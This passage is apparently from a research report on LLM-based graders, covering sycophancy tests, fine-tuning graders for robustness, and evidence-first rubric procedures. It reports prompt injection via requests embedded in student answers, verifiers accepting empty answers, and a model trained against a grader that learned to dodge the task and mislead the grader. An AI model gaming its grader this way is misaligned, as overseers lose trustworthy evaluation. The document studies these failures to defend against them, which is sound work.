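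That makes 18 versions. One more with no request and another with neutral text of similar length bring the total to 20, or 20,000 marks per checkpoint. For each version, the researchers would decide in advance which mark the evidence supports. A reliable test result should change the mark and a bare assertion shouldn't, so a grader that never changed its marks would also fail. The outcome measure is the share of marks that move towards the request by more than the evidence justifies, beyond the movement seen with neutral text.

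If training taught the grader to defer, the teacher's bare assertions should gain influence between the SFT checkpoint and the one trained on the original comparisons, and should do so again with the fresh sample. If the rise appears with only one sample, fitting error is more likely. If the grader is confused about instructions, the student's requests should work in both directions, and should already work at the SFT checkpoint. If the cause is weak judgement, grades should move mainly on work that the grader also marks wrongly or inconsistently without any request.

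The sample size limits what the experiment can detect. For two checkpoints with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on its own separate set of $n$ items, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With both rates near 30% and 1,000 items each, this is $1.96\sqrt{0.42/1000}$, or about 4 percentage points. That is easily enough to detect a rise like the 20 points Blank and colleagues found in Olmo 3, but barely enough to detect the 4-point rises that were typical when preference training increased sycophancy in the broader comparison of three model families.

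Having every checkpoint mark the same items helps, because the margin then depends mainly on how often two checkpoints behave differently on an item.

| Comparison | Items | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints, separate items | 1,000 each | ±4.0 |
| Two checkpoints, separate items | 4,000 each | ±2.0 |
| Two checkpoints, same items, different outcomes on 25% | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| Two checkpoints, same items, different outcomes on 10% | 1,000 | ±2.0 |
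| Change in the gap between raising and lowering, separate items | 1,000 in each of four groups | ±5.7 |

Pairing may help only a little. Huang and Cai found that preference training changed which cases a model gave way on, so two checkpoints with similar averages could still differ on many items. The last row matters most for choosing between the accounts, because several of their predictions concern a change in a gap, such as whether preference training makes requests for higher marks succeed more often than requests for lower ones. If the groups used separate items, estimating that change with a margin of 4 points would take about 2,000 items in each group.

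More items wouldn't account for the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same comparisons can produce somewhat different models, so a difference between a single pair of checkpoints might not recur. The researchers would need to repeat each kind of preference training several times, as Lamparth and colleagues did with four runs per setting, and check that the differences between kinds of training are larger than the differences between repeats.

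## Training graders for accuracy and resistance to pressure

Developers can train a grader to resist pressure without knowing why it gives in. The most direct way is to train it on work for which they already know the correct verdict, including cases where something irrelevant points towards the wrong verdict. The reward then depends on whether the verdict is correct, not on whether people like it. *The Compliance Paradox* calls for adjudicative robustness, and several groups have now tried training for it this way.

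### One training example and its score

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, train a grader to pick the better of two answers. Suppose the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer correctly gives 0.9, and the other gives 0.11 and cites a textbook in support. The grader works through the example four times, and each attempt earns

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict is correct}] - 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{format is wrong}]$$

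If the grader chooses 0.9 in three attempts and 0.11 in one, all in the right format, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and attempts with below-average rewards less likely. If all four attempts get the same reward, the grader learns nothing from the example.

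Numerical marks need a reward that distinguishes a near miss from a bad one. For scores from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues used

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the correct score and $\hat{s}$ is the grader's. If the correct score is 4, a grader that gives 4 earns 1, one that gives 6 earns 0.95 and one that gives 9 earns 0.69. An invalid score earns −1.

A grader can't increase either reward by being agreeable unless the labels are biased towards agreement. How well the method works therefore depends on how reliable its source of correct verdicts is.

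### Two exams, each marked twice

The most detailed test on real exam scripts comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-vision exam with 570 students, marked out of 35, and a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, marked out of about 65. Two people had independently marked every script. The researchers measured an LLM grader's error as the average distance between its total for a student and the mean of the two human totals.

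With an ordinary prompt, 17 open models had errors of 2.85 to 7.49 marks on the vision exam. The researchers then added a short "strict grader" instruction, of the kind a teacher might write. It told the model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never to give partial credit if a task didn't run correctly. With this instruction, 14 of the 17 models had errors of 8 marks or more, which the researchers defined as unusable. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero. The closed models did much better. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

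The ban on partial credit was enough by itself to make Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B stop grading. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two sentences about withholding credit, Mistral's error was still 25 marks. The harsh tone alone moved the error by less than two marks in the three models tested.

This could be too much obedience, but the instruction came from the person who sets the standard. If a teacher wants no partial credit for code that doesn't run, lower marks are correct, and comparing them with human marks given under the ordinary rubric makes the grading look worse than it is. Even so, some of the zeros are indefensible under any standard. Both human markers gave one student's answer 12 out of 12, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave it 0, even though the breakdown in the model's written reasons added up to 10. Of the answers to that question that the model scored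 at zero, 20% received some credit in its written reasons.

Habibullah and colleagues considered whether the models were struggling with a conflict between the instruction and the rubric, which requires partial credit. If so, removing the detailed mark breakdown should have reduced the error, but it increased the error in all five models they tried. They leave the cause open.

On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. The improvement was mostly luck, because 15 of the 17 models had marked this exam too generously with the ordinary prompt, and harsher marking cancelled some of that error. A school that tried the instruction only on this exam might have concluded that it made some graders more accurate.

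### When a grader is as good as a human marker

The two human totals differed by 2.61 marks on average on the vision exam and by 5.13 on the machine-learning exam. Comparing an AI grader's error with these differences favours the AI, because its error is measured against the mean of the two markers, which is less noisy than either marker alone. An error below 2.61 on the vision exam therefore doesn't show that the AI is as good as a person.

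Suppose human marks scatter independently around a fair mark with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two markers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or 2.83. If an AI grader's marks had a standard deviation of 2.4, the difference between its mark and the mean of the two human marks would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2.4^2+2}$, or 2.79. The grader would appear more accurate than the human markers even though it was 20% noisier than either of them.

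The researchers therefore also treated the AI as a third marker. For each student they calculated

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|AI - G_1| + |AI - G_2|\big) - |G_1 - G_2|$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two human totals. If the humans give 24 and 28 and the AI gives 27, its average distance from them is 2 and $d$ is −2. If the AI gives 31, its average distance is 5 and $d$ is +1. An average below zero means that the AI disagrees with the human markers less than they disagree with each other. In the example with scattered marks, this happens only if the AI is less noisy than a person.

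By this test, and without extra training, Gemini 3 Flash was better than a human marker on the vision exam, GPT-5.5 was about equal, and Claude Opus 5 was worse. Because the test can't detect mistakes that both human markers share, Habibullah and colleagues describe a better result as more reliable, not more correct.

### Fine-tuning on human marks

The researchers then fine-tuned five small open models, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 examples from both exams. Each example contained the usual grading prompt and one student's answer to one question, and the target was the mean of the two human marks. If the markers gave 9 and 10, the model learned to reply with 9.5. The researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

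They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of the size they used adds less than 1% as many weights as the matrix contains.

The table gives results for students whose scripts weren't in the training data. The last two columns show the largest increase in error on the vision exam under any of three harsh instructions, including the strict one.

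| Grader | Vision exam, error before | After | Machine-learning exam, error before | After | Effect of harsh instructions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 | 1.84 | 6.48 | 3.40 | +5.40 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 | 1.89 | 7.70 | 3.29 | +19.75 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 | 1.75 | 8.60 | 3.45 | +12.51 | +0.07 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 | 1.88 | 4.66 | 3.53 | +5.81 | +0.05 |
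| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.99 | 2.01 | 12.30 | 3.37 | +17.28 | −0.05 |
| Gap between two human markers | 2.83 | | 5.19 | | | |

Before fine-tuning, all five models were worse than a human marker on both exams. Afterwards, they were better than a human by the third-marker test in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and level in the other, though some of the leads on the vision exam were very small. No harsh instruction increased any model's error by more than 0.32 marks on either exam.

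Changing the prompt worked less well. When four of the affected models marked each rubric item separately, only one returned to the usable range. The researchers also had each model mark once with the strict instruction and once without it, then settle the differences in a third pass. All four returned to the usable range, but only to roughly their ordinary level, because in the third pass they mostly kept the marks they had given without the instruction.

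The adapters left the original weights unchanged, along with anything preference training had done to them, so developers can remove at least this weakness without undoing preference training. Learning how people mark seems to have been enough to remove it, since the training data had only one example per student and question and the models never saw the same script under both harsh and ordinary instructions.

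The study doesn't show that fine-tuned graders resist deliberate manipulation. All the instructions came from the person running the grader. The researchers didn't add requests to students' scripts, and nobody argued with a verdict. It may also be harder to train graders to resist pressure to raise marks. Under a lenient instruction, four of the models moved by at most 0.39 marks, but Qwen3-Coder-30B's error rose by 1.02 on the vision exam and 1.81 on the machine-learning exam.

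Ignoring harsh instructions can also be a fault, because a teacher may want stricter marking. A grader that barely reacts to them might have learned to reproduce the old markers' habits whatever the teacher wants. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the rubric for an exam the grader had trained on and check that the marks changed accordingly.

### Training against irrelevant cues

A grader can reach a wrong verdict because it can't judge the work or because something irrelevant sways it. Zhou and colleagues separate the two by looking only at verdicts that were right before they added an irrelevant cue:

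$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{right verdicts that become wrong with the cue}}{\text{right verdicts without the cue}}$$

If a grader gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and the cue turns 20 of those into errors, its sensitivity is 25%. The researchers tested 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers that agree with the user and answers that a majority supposedly favours. Sensitivity also includes right verdicts that become wrong at random. With the cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong ones to right, so its sensitivity of 10.2% partly reflects random changes.

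Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 26.9%. Training on ordinary comparisons, with reasoning examples followed by GRPO, reduced this to 20.7%. Adding comparisons that contained misleading cues reduced it to 10.8%. The resulting grader scored slightly lower on four general benchmarks than the version trained without the cues, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, but it still beat the untrained model on all four.

However, the trained grader may not have learned to ignore the cues. It was right on 72.1% of comparisons without them and 77.4% with them, while the untrained model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 61.4%. For most of the biases, the cue favoured the worse answer in both the training data and the test, so a grader could do well by counting the cue against an answer. Such a grader might penalise a student who cites a real authority for a correct claim. Another possible reason for the rise is that the altered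 comparisons were easier, since the researchers kept only those on which a stronger model still agreed with the human preference. Attaching the same cues to the better answers would help show whether the grader ignores them or counts them against an answer.

Reasoning before the verdict also helps, even without training the grader. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning first raised the average consistency of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from about 85% to about 91% under six kinds of irrelevant cue.

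Some graders accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run failed. The model being trained had started to produce very short responses that solved nothing, and the verifier, a grader that checks answers against a reference solution, kept rewarding them. On one benchmark, the verifier (Qwen2.5-72B) accepted 51% of empty answers, while GPT-4o accepted 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%. An empty answer contains no claim or request, so deference can't easily explain these errors.

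Training on verdicts fixed most of the problem. An earlier group had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 answers labelled by Qwen2.5-72B. The verifier accepted only 0.1% of empty answers on the same benchmark, so it didn't share that model's weakness there. On another benchmark, though, it accepted one kind of empty answer 11.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples without a real solution, all labelled as wrong, and retrained from the same starting model. This reduced the rate for that kind of answer to 0.1%, although a larger version of the new verifier still accepted some kinds about 5% of the time. The new 7-billion-parameter verifier's agreement with human judgments on 500 ordinary answers was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

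### Biased labels and ageing graders

Training on verdicts can also make a grader less consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had graders compare pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. Five of six fine-tuned graders were more consistent than their starting models. The exception, JudgeLRM-3B, gave conflicting verdicts on 75.7% of closely matched pairs, compared with 68.7% for its starting model.

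Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to biases in the training data. Those biases can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM improved, with its figure falling from 81.5% to 64.3%. They suggest that the smaller model was more prone to learning quirks of the data. Retraining the smaller model on cleaned data would test this.

Human labels are noisy too. When different people judged the two orders, their verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of the closely matched pairs.

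A grader can be consistent and still biased, for example if it consistently prefers the longer answer. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the fine-tuned grader Prometheus-7B-V2.0 was more consistent than its starting model. But Zhou and colleagues measured Prometheus's bias sensitivity at 42.4%, the highest of the 18 graders they tested. They conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than existing fine-tuned graders. However, many of the general-purpose models were newer and much larger, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

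Fine-tuned graders can also become less accurate when they grade answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders on maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They tried three models and three training methods, and in all nine combinations accuracy was lower on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

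Part of the drop may occur because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A Llama grader trained with SFT lost 4.1 points, and training it on the newer answers instead recovered only 0.3. With DPO, the same model lost 5.5 points and training on newer answers gained 7.0, so outdated data did hurt that grader. Developers don't always have to start again, since further training on newer answers brought two of the three old DPO graders to within a point of graders trained only on those answers.

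New questions caused larger drops, of up to 10.2 points compared with new answers to questions the grader had trained on. This matters for the KAUST results because the test and training groups had answered the same questions. When Habibullah and colleagues trained on one exam and tested on the other, the average error was 3.57 marks on the vision exam and 5.36 on the machine-learning exam. Both errors were smaller than before training but larger than the human gaps of 2.83 and 5.19. To reach human level, the researchers needed marks from the exam being graded, and they used 80% of the students' marked exams for training. A school would save little work in the first year, though it could benefit later if it reused the questions.

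### Using a trained grader to train other models

A grader faces a harder test when its scores become the reward for another model. To study this, Liu and colleagues used scores from GPT-OSS-120B, their "gold-standard" grader, to train smaller graders, only some of which reasoned before scoring. They then trained other models to earn high scores from the smaller graders, while tracking how GPT-OSS-120B scored the results.

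Training against graders that didn't reason led to over-optimisation, and the gold standard's scores eventually fell. Larger graders only delayed this, and providing a rubric for each task didn't prevent it either.

When models were trained against reasoning graders, the gold-standard grader's scores for them kept rising, sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way and found that it had consistently learned to avoid the task and mislead the grader into approving. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a popular benchmark. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing section, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard grader's instructions to target the trick, but the grader still didn't catch it.

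Standard accuracy tests gave little warning of these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter grader with rubrics but no reasoning scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 89.3. Yet the gold standard gave low scores to models trained against the first grader and high scores to models trained against the second. The reasoning graders had been trained on the gold standard's own written reasoning. This step seems to have mattered, because models trained against reasoning graders that skipped it did not score well with the gold standard. One plausible explanation is that the graders had learned to miss the same faults as the gold standard, so writing that got past them also got past it. Developers who want to use a grader as a reward therefore need to train a model against it and have people read what the model writes,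 since a second AI grader may miss the same faults.

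## Grading procedures that put the evidence first

A school that can't fine-tune a grader on its own marked scripts can still change the grading procedure. In evidence-first grading, the grader must find evidence for each part of a mark before awarding that part, and ordinary software checks the evidence and adds up the marks. Nagl proposes such a procedure for law exams. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a similar one, called RULERS, and tested it on essays and other short texts.

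### One answer, step by step

Suppose a four-mark science question asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one after both have been in the same room overnight. A student writes: "Metal conducts heat better than wood. It takes heat out of your hand faster, and that is why it feels colder. Some people say both spoons are at the same temperature, but the metal one really is colder." The student then claims that the answer deserves full marks.

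The teacher settles the rubric before anyone opens a script. Here it has four items worth one mark each: the spoons are at the same temperature, metal conducts heat better, heat flows from the hand into the spoon, and the faster loss of heat causes the feeling of cold. In RULERS, a language model turns the official rubric into a checklist of 20 items. The software then stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and applies the same checklist to every text. When Hong and colleagues repeated the conversion three times for each of their four rubrics, the model added almost no items that the original didn't support. But locking a vague rubric doesn't make it clearer. In Nagl's proposal, the examiner has to review any rubric that a model drafts. If the examiner finds a fault during marking, they must correct it in a new version and regrade the changed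 criteria on every script marked under the old one.

The grader then decides each item separately. Nagl recommends yes-or-no decisions because graders agree on them more often, although some of that agreement comes from discarding information about partly correct work. The system also needs separate labels for items that don't apply, items the grader is unsure about, and checks that failed. Otherwise the software would count them all as zero.

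Before crediting an item, the grader copies a passage from the answer, and a program searches the answer for those exact words. For each item, the table shows a relevant passage and the decision a careful marker would make.

| Item | Passage | Does the program find it? | Correct decision | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same temperature | "both spoons are at the same temperature" | Yes | Not met, because the student rejects the idea | 0 |
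| Metal conducts better | "Metal conducts heat better than wood" | Yes | Met | 1 |
| Heat leaves the hand | "takes heat out of your hand" | Yes | Met | 1 |
| Faster loss feels colder | "that is why it feels colder" | Yes | Met | 1 |

If the program can't find a quoted passage, the grader has misquoted the student or invented the words. Nagl treats this as a fault in the grading system, so the system should try again, abstain or call in the examiner, and never take marks off the student for it.

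Code then adds up the marks and gets three. This step matters because language models make mistakes in addition. It would also have prevented the zero that Habibullah and colleagues saw a grader give to an answer its own written reasons had credited with 10 marks. RULERS scores each trait, such as organisation, with a simple formula:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of checklist items for the trait, and $d_j$ is 0, 1 or 2 for an item that is absent, partly present or clearly present. With five items scored 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, $\mu$ is 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait's score is $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$.

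Finally, a person reviews doubtful cases. Nagl's list of these includes contradictory answers, failed quotation checks, approaches the rubric didn't foresee and marks close to the pass mark, even when the grader is confident. The spoon answer might qualify, since the student explains the feeling by conduction and then says the metal really is colder. This step can require a lot of human work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human marking.

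### Where an unsupported request can still get through

The student's claim to deserve full marks should earn nothing, because no item awards a mark for it. The grader also sets no overall score, so it can't go from 40 to 100 in one step, as a grader that returns a single number can. To give an undeserved mark, it would have to make a false decision about a particular item and attach a passage to it.

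The claim could still sway the grader, which sees the whole answer, including the claim, when it decides the first item. The grader could then mark that item as met and cite "both spoons are at the same temperature". The program would find those words in the answer, and the total would become four. The grader could even cite the claim as evidence, since it is also in the answer. An item as vague as "overall quality" would make this easier, and Nagl rejects any pool of marks that the grader can award on a general impression.

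A rubric alone is weak protection against instructions embedded in answers. Nagl cites a study in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, on average, against graders that used rubrics. Requiring quotations might lower that rate, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't add requests for credit to the texts they scored. A school could also keep the student's text apart from the grader's instructions, which would help with a different part of the problem.

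### Running the work

When the work is a computer program, the best evidence usually comes from running it. A request can influence a test result less easily than a quotation, because the grader doesn't choose or interpret the result.

The rubric in *The Compliance Paradox* assigned 60 of its 100 marks to correct behaviour on standard inputs and edge cases. If test results had decided those marks, a program that failed every test could have scored at most 40, below the pass mark of 50, whatever the student had asked for. Measurements of speed and memory use would have decided another 30 marks, leaving the grader to judge only the 10 for format.

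The program has to run outside the grader. Moon and colleagues found that having a grader write test cases before scoring didn't remove its biases. Tests also cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and the models Wen and colleagues studied learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, even if the only mistake is a missing bracket, so a teacher who wants to give partial credit still needs someone or something to read the code.

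### How well the systems agree with human markers

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones (1 is still perfect agreement). RULERS has a calibration step that uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the grader's output to the human scale, so they applied the same step to a grader that gave only one overall score. These are their results with GPT-4o mini as the grader.

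| Task | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | RULERS without quotations | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS clearly beat the single score on both kinds of essay, but the quotations contributed little of the gain. Removing them lowered agreement in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.05, and the standard errors for the version without quotations were 0.02 to 0.04. The quotations may therefore help agreement a little, but their main benefit is that a person can check them.

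The calibration step complicates the comparison because it used only one number from the single-score grader but several from RULERS. In the essay that Hong and colleagues describe in detail, calibration turned four trait scores averaging 3.5 into a 4, which matched the human score. One of the inputs was the essay's length, so two essays with identical checklist decisions could get different marks because one is longer. Nagl argues that fitting weights to human scores changes the grading standard itself, so the examiner has to approve it.

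Another approach borrows from evidence-centred design, a framework test developers use to decide what they want to know about a student, what would count as evidence of it and which task will produce that evidence. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) organised a grading prompt this way in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had to identify features of a pupil's story that matched the rubric and consider whether something else, such as copying or length, could explain them. The model scored 1,500 stories from three school grades on a scale from 0 to 4.

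The evidence-centred prompts did better than the conventional ones in every comparison. Averaged over the three grades, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.70 without example answers and from 0.70 to 0.85 with them. Two human raters agreed with each other at about 0.95. The larger gain may have come from the examples, because each one in the evidence-centred prompt included an analysis of why it deserved its score, while conventional examples give only the score. The prompts without examples also differed in how they described the task and the skill, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking for evidence first.

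### False alarms in a working system

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 graders to look for faults in what its AI products write, such as false claims or excessive praise. These graders don't mark students' work, but they show the problems that can arise when graders run at scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that they flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second model couldn't corroborate 94% of them. On one day, an upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy grader cut its pass rate from 97% to 11%, although the products hadn't changed. A school that locks its rubric should therefore also lock the version of the model that applies it.

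Rohlfs and colleagues chose a model for each grader separately and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted. They also ran many of the graders several times on the same output and reported a fault only if every run found one. On 2,482 artificial test cases, reports fell from 4,002 to 88, while the genuine faults among them rose from 24 to 43. The graders also caught all 570 examples of severe faults. These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because the team used the same test cases to choose the settings. The team also didn't measure the effect of each change separately. They usually ask graders to quote evidence, but they give no figure for how much this helps.

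The rewriting often meant simplifying checklists in which one failed item could fail the whole output. If each of ten items has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 18%. The need to simplify these checklists seems to be weaker evidence against splitting a rubric into items when the mark scheme adds them up, because a student then loses only one mark for a false decision.

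Repetition also helps only with mistakes that vary between runs. If a grader has a 20% chance of a false alarm on each run, three independent runs will all raise one only 0.8% of the time, but repetition won't catch a mistake the grader makes every time. MagicSchool's rule also lets doubtful cases pass, which suits a small team with too many reports to read. In an exam, the equivalent rule would give students credit that their answers don't support.

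### The case for a single rubric

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for one score. They compared this with four more elaborate methods, and their headline result is that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But that figure compares newer or larger models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric, not one method with another.

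Each cell in the table below shows the average error as a percentage of the scale, first with a single rubric and then with a split one.

| Task and method of splitting | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, criteria derived by a model | 13.4 → 13.6 | 11.9 → 15.5 | 12.8 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 16.7 | 13.6 → 18.0 |
| Whether an AI complied with harmful requests, criteria derived by a model | 9.8 → 23.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 13.3 → 38.7 |
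| Biology answers, one item at a time | 12.0 → 14.4 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 26.3 → 15.5 |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA, one item at a time | 3.8 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 | 10.5 → 13.1 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Splitting made the grader less accurate in 17 of 20 comparisons, which is a serious problem for anyone proposing a checklist. Poor criteria may be part of the reason. In the first two rows, a model broke up a rubric that people had written for an overall judgment, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples. They suspect the weights fitted those examples too closely. The biology answers were graded with something closer to an ordinary mark scheme, with up to 22 expert-written items per question. There, splitting helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though with only 48 answers most of these differences could be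 chance. But marking one item at a time also hurt all five models on the last task, so poor criteria can't be the whole explanation.

All five models are now old, and none reasoned before answering. The comparison also didn't include quotation checks. Newer work on smaller graders suggests the opposite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that in seven of eight settings, asking about all the items in one call gave less accurate decisions than asking about each item separately. Accuracy fell most for a 3-billion-parameter grader, which became too generous.

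A detailed rubric often improves a grader's accuracy, but asking for a separate decision on each item may not, at least with a strong grader. In a study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and the grading scheme raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, although the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. On four American law exams, the professor's rubric also helped GPT-5, but asking it to score each element of the rubric brought no further improvement. A school could still want itemised decisions because it can check them, but it should first compare their accuracy with that of a single score on its own scripts. It wouldn't necessarily need a separate call for every item, since RULERS decides all 20 items in one call.

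### How strict the evidence threshold should be

Suppose the student had written only that metal "draws the warmth away". A strict grader might withhold the mark for heat leaving the hand because the answer doesn't say where the warmth comes from, while a lenient one would infer it from the question.

Zhang and colleagues varied this threshold. The strict instruction was to count a requirement as met only if the response satisfied it directly, and to treat indirect or ambiguous support as a failure. The permissive instruction was to count a requirement as met if the response as a whole reasonably supported it. A third version had no extra instruction. The researchers then measured how consistent the graders' decisions were across the three versions.

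The grading procedure affected how much the threshold mattered. In seven of eight settings, decisions were most stable when the grader gave its verdict before explaining it. In six of eight, they were less stable when it judged all the items together. Scores from 0 to 10 appeared more stable than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours scores, because it counts a changed verdict as a complete reversal and a move from 6 to 7 as a tenth of one.

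This experiment doesn't show which threshold is best, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report which one gave the most accurate decisions. They also used only the version without an extra instruction when they used graders to train other models. More stability isn't always better either, because if a teacher tells a grader to be strict, it should withhold some marks it would otherwise give.

### Does the quoted evidence decide the mark?

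A real quotation may be irrelevant, or the grader may give it the wrong weight. Nagl accepts this and separates three questions: whether the passage exists, whether it means in context what the grader takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the marks. A program that searches for the quoted words can check only the first. It also doesn't help with omissions, because when a student leaves something out there is no passage to quote.

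Weighing is probably the hardest of these for a grader. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three answers 85 to 90 marks out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric can define in advance which errors should fail an answer, but the study didn't test whether that would have changed the grader's marks.

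A second objection is that the written reasons may not have produced the verdict. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this, finding that in seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than those written beforehand. The later explanations can't have caused the verdicts, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence of how the grader reached its decision.

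Their results also cast doubt on putting evidence first. Graders that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best trained models in 12 of 16 comparisons, counting ties. This included all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter grader but only four of eight with a 20-billion-parameter one, possibly because a weak grader writes a mistaken explanation and then sticks to it. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that asking for step-by-step reasoning, without the evidence-centred structure, lowered agreement from 0.63 to 0.52. Both results suggest that making a grader write something before it gives a score isn't enough, though neither involves quotations checked by a program.

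If code adds up the marks, the total has to follow from the decisions on the items, which answers part of the objection. To find out whether a passage affected one of those decisions, the school can delete the passage and mark the answer again. The spoon answer should drop from three marks to two if "Metal conducts heat better than wood" is deleted, but stay at three if only the claim to deserve full marks is. Nagl proposes running tests like these before a grader marks any real scripts, along with checks that padding doesn't raise a mark and that a fair paraphrase doesn't change it.

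Quotations can be useful even when they didn't cause the verdict, because a teacher can judge whether a short passage supports a mark, and a student can dispute a specific item. That depends on the teacher checking. Nagl notes that second markers drift towards a grade they have already seen, and recommends that examiners form their own view before looking at the grader's. Nobody has yet tested how often examiners would catch a confident mistake in such a system. A wrong mark with a genuine quotation may not trigger an automatic warning, so a school would also have to recheck a random sample of the marks its system did not flag.
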